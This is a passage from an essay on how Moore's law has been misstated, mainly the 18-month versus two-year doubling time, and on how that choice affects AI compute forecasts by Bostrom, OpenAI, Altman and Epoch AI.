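Robert Noyce probably did the most to obscure which quantity was doubling. In 1977 he described the industry to a wide readership in two articles, *Large-scale integration* in *Science* and the opening piece of Scientific American's special issue *Microelectronics*. Both used the graph from Moore's 1975 talk. The *Science* version had the same points, with no data added for the two years since, and the Scientific American version was a simplified drawing with the same slope.

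But Noyce changed the caption. Moore had limited his caption to "complex integrated circuits". Noyce's was "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", which reads as if the points were typical chips. His readers also had no way to know why the graph had no points between 1965 and 1968. They saw almost two decades of unbroken doubling, and Noyce told them there had been no significant departure from Moore's law.

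In 1981 the editor of a collection that reprinted the second article called it perhaps the most famous statement on microelectronics and said that other writers had widely copied its graphs. This is only circumstantial evidence that Noyce shaped the popular idea of the law, but the evidence for any other early article is no stronger.

Later writers added the wrong rate and the wrong author. In *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, a report on an event where Moore spoke, Ferguson (2007) made all three mistakes in one sentence, writing that Moore had published in 1965 the idea that processing power doubles every 18 months. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* includes Moore's denial of the 18-month figure but gets the order of events wrong. In its account, the industry started with 18 months and Moore "reconfirmed" two years in 1975. Moore had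 no earlier two-year forecast to reconfirm, as the museum's own quotation from the 1965 article shows.

Readers can misread the percentages even in a correct history. IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958* puts the growth in components per chip from 1965 to 2015 at eight orders of magnitude, "averaging about 37 percent a year". That figure is a continuous rate, equivalent to growth of about 45 percent from one year to the next. Compounding 37 percent once a year for 50 years gives a 7-million-fold increase instead of a 100-million-fold one.

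### The cost of a wrong rate

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 | about 1 million | 10 years |
| 18 months | about 102 | about 10,300 | 15 years |
| 24 months | 32 | 1,024 | 20 years |

If the true doubling time is 24 months and a forecaster uses 18, the forecast after t years is too high by a factor of 2^(t/6). That is a factor of two after six years and about ten after twenty. Errors in dates are milder, because the forecaster expects a gain of any size to take three-quarters of the true time.

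In Microprocessor Report, Halfhill used all three doubling rates to project component counts to 2004, starting with 50 components in 1965. The right-hand column below repeats his calculation starting with Intel's first processor, the 4004, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971.

| Doubling time | Prediction for 2004, from 1965 | Prediction for 2026, from 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion | 83 quintillion |
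| 18 months | 3.3 billion | 251 trillion |
| 24 months | 37 million | 437 billion |
| Real processors | 125 to 592 million | 336 billion, on several dies |

Halfhill judged the 24-month prediction for 2004 "just about right", which is generous. The smallest processor in his table, a Pentium 4, had more than three times as many transistors as predicted, and the largest, an Itanium 2, had sixteen times as many. By ratio, the Itanium was closer to the 18-month prediction, which was less than six times its actual transistor count.

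The two-year rate does badly here because Halfhill started it ten years too early. Moore never applied it to the decade before 1975, when the number of components per chip was doubling almost every year. Starting from the 32,768 components of the largest 1975 chip, the two-year rate gives about 760 million for 2004, only 28 percent more than the Itanium had. The cheaper Pentium 4 had about a sixth of the forecast number, so the forecast is close only for the largest chips.

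For 2026, the answer depends on what counts as a chip. The 336 billion transistors belong to Rubin, an AI processor that Nvidia announced in January 2026. Rubin combines more than one die in a single package, and no die has more than half of the transistors. The package has about three-quarters of the number that the two-year rate predicts, and its largest die has less than two-fifths. Counting a second die of the same size doubles the total, which equals two years of progress at that rate.

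Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law,' guiding chip design* mentions a much larger chip, unveiled in 2024, with 4 trillion transistors. This chip, Cerebras's third Wafer-Scale Engine, is made by leaving most of a wafer in one piece instead of cutting it into dice. It counts as a single die, but it has more transistors than other chips because of its area. It had 18 times as many transistors as the two-year rate predicts for 2024, but only a twenty-fifth as many as the 18-month rate predicts. Since even a chip the size of a dinner plate falls that far short, 18 months is clearly the wrong rate for transistor counts over this period.

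### Accurate, or only adjusted?

A sceptic can say that Moore's law looks accurate because people kept redefining it as the industry changed. Moore's 1965 forecast was about economics, but by 1975 he was explaining growth by technical causes. By the early 1980s people treated the law as a rule about DRAM, the densest product on the market. Processors would have fallen below the curve, so people left them off the graphs. They returned later, when people also began to measure the law by processor speed.

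On this view, "Moore's law" is a series of different laws with one name. Moore's cautious wording in 1975 also left the industry room to adopt whatever rate came next, such as the 26 months measured for DRAM density, and call that the law. Moore did not mind people stretching the term. He wrote in 2006 that people had come to connect his name with nearly any exponential change in technology. If he dwelt on his actual predictions, he wrote, "I might restrict the definition of Moore's law".

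The sceptic is right about the name but mostly wrong about the two-year forecast. Moore announced it before growth slowed and gave a reason for it. He knew about Intel's unreleased chips, which makes the forecast less remarkable, but that knowledge also led him to expect the slowdown five years later than it came. This error shows that the forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong.

Keeping the quantity fixed is a better test. The count on the largest conventional chip rose from 32,768 components in 1975 to 336 billion transistors in 2026, doubling every 26 months. For a single die, the doubling time was between 27 and 28 months. The two-year forecast was therefore off by two to four months, a small error after half a century, although it compounds to a factor of between four and ten in the count.

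Competition helps explain why the rate lasted. For the 64K generation of DRAM, most American companies tried to get ahead by using new techniques they would need for 256K chips, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Ten years before, a delay at a few American companies could have held up the whole generation, but now foreign rivals took their customers. Trying to move faster than the usual pace could therefore hurt a company as much as falling behind it.

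People are still redefining Moore's law. According to Live Science, the standard form of the law probably ended in 2016, because Intel took five years to move from one manufacturing generation to the next. Intel's *Press Kit* says the pace continues and sets a goal of a trillion transistors "on a package". Both can be right, because a company can put more dies in a package without making transistors smaller. Intel's definition also requires transistor counts to double "with minimal rise in cost", which is closer to the 1965 article than most versions. Extra silicon costs money, so packages that grow mainly by adding dies will have trouble meeting that condition.

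### Eighteen months in forecasts about AI

Writers on AI have used the law mostly to estimate when computers will be powerful enough for some purpose, or to show how fast AI is progressing by comparison. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) asked when the fastest supercomputer would match the human brain. He started with a 1997 machine that performed 1.5 trillion operations a second and used two estimates of the brain's capacity, 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second.

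He described Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, but added that recent data suggested 12. For the lower estimate, doubling every 12 months gave a date of 2004, and doubling every 18 months gave 2008. For the higher estimate, the dates were 2015 and 2024. Moore's two years would have given about 2010 for the lower estimate and 2030 for the higher.

Bostrom's argument depends on the speed of a whole supercomputer, which grows faster than the two-year transistor rate because owners can buy more processors as well as better ones. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations a second on the standard ranking test in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, doubling about every 15 months. Both dates fall inside his ranges. His rates suited the quantity he was forecasting, even though neither was Moore's forecast for transistors.

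Bostrom wrote in a note, "It is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says." He listed the competing rates and pointed out that the original forecast was not about speed. He proposed keeping the name but applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That would suit his argument better than a transistor count, but it would make the name still more ambiguous. In his later essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he gave the doubling time of computing power as eighteen months to two years.

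A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used the 18-month rate for the opposite purpose. It argued that exponential growth in machine intelligence need not bring an explosion, since computing power had already improved about ten-billion-fold without changing the nature of human existence. That improvement takes 50 years at 18 months per doubling, but computing power would improve only 34-million-fold in that time if it doubled every two years. The slower rate weakens the argument, which depends on the past gain having been enormous, though a 34-million-fold gain is still very large.

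OpenAI changed the doubling period it gave for Moore's law from 18 months to two years when it corrected its article *AI and compute* (2018). The article, published in May 2018, analyzed how much compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) developers had used to train the largest AI systems since 2012. In the original version, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves, compute had doubled every 3.5 months and grown more than 300,000-fold, while Moore's law, with its "18-month doubling period", would have given only a 12-fold increase. In the corrected version, compute doubles every 3.4 months, and Moore's law, with a two-year doubling period, would have given a 7-fold increase.

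The correction hardly affects the main point, since 300,000 is far larger than either 12 or 7. The choice of quantity matters more, because a training run's compute depends on how many chips the developer uses and how long they run, as well as how fast they are. OpenAI attributed the growth primarily to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the gap between the two curves therefore comes from higher spending and parallel computing, not from chips improving faster than Moore had forecast. The 3.4-month doubling time also depends on which systems and years are included. A larger set of systems, extended to 2022, gives 5.7 months.

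The choice of rate greatly affects a comparison that OpenAI added later. OpenAI looked at older AI systems, beginning with the perceptron of 1959, an early machine that learned from examples, and found that their training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 450 times as much growth over those 53 years. That difference is too large to be measurement error, since OpenAI considered its older estimates accurate to about a factor of ten. Under the 18-month definition that the article originally used, early AI would have fallen far behind Moore's law.

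Journalists then applied the 18-month figure to transistors. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* reported OpenAI's first version as a doubling of the number of transistors every 18 months, which would yield "a twelve-fold increase in performance". This treats transistor count and performance as the same thing.

In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, which "changed the world at 2x every 18 months". Altman didn't say what doubled, but DevX said it was the number of transistors on a microchip.

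Altman's argument is about cost, so it is natural to compare it with how fast electronics became cheaper. In his 1975 talk, Moore said that the cost per function had fallen "several thousand-fold" since integrated circuits began, which means that it halved roughly every 14 months. An 18-month rate is therefore a little slow for costs in the early industry, although it is too fast for long-run growth in transistor counts.

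None of this affects his conclusion, because a tenfold fall each year halves the cost every 3.6 months, far faster than any version of Moore's law. His example is weaker support for the exact figure. He cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token, the unit of text that companies charge for, between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Even over a full 18 months, that is a 28-fold fall each year, nearly three times his general rate. The example also compares two different models, whose prices depend on profit margins and software as well as on chips.

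In the same essay Altman suggested that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and using the wrong doubling time distorts a forecast of intelligence less than a forecast of resources. Over ten years, resources would double 6.7 times at the eighteen-month rate and five times at the two-year rate. If the two-year rate were correct, a forecast using eighteen months would overstate resources by a factor of about three, but the gain in intelligence by only a third.

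### How fast AI chips improve

Current figures for AI hardware vary just as widely, because some describe a single chip and others describe everything companies have bought. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a November 2026 estimate, based on chip sales, that total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. The second figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

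| Quantity | Doubling time | Rises when companies buy more chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | yes |
| Capacity for running AI agents, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 5.5 months | yes |
| Total compute capacity, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 8.7 months | yes |
| Speed of a leading AI chip, up to 2024 | about 23 months | no |
| AI chip performance per dollar, up to 2024 | about 32 months | no |

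The last two rows correspond to growth of about 43 and 30 percent a year. Both rates are for chips that do arithmetic at the same precision. Manufacturers often advertise larger gains, partly because new chips can work with shorter numbers, which take less time to process.

Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, while the average chip became only about 1.2 times as powerful. The larger number of chips accounted for nearly three-quarters of the doubling, and part of the rest came from a shift in sales towards existing, more powerful models.

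Moore's two-year doubling time is therefore about right for the speed of a single AI chip, although he was forecasting something else. An 18-month doubling time is too short for chip speed and much too short for performance per dollar. A laboratory that planned its budget around the 18-month figure would expect a dollar to buy about 100 times as much computing after ten years. If performance per dollar grew by 30 percent a year, a dollar would buy about 14 times as much.
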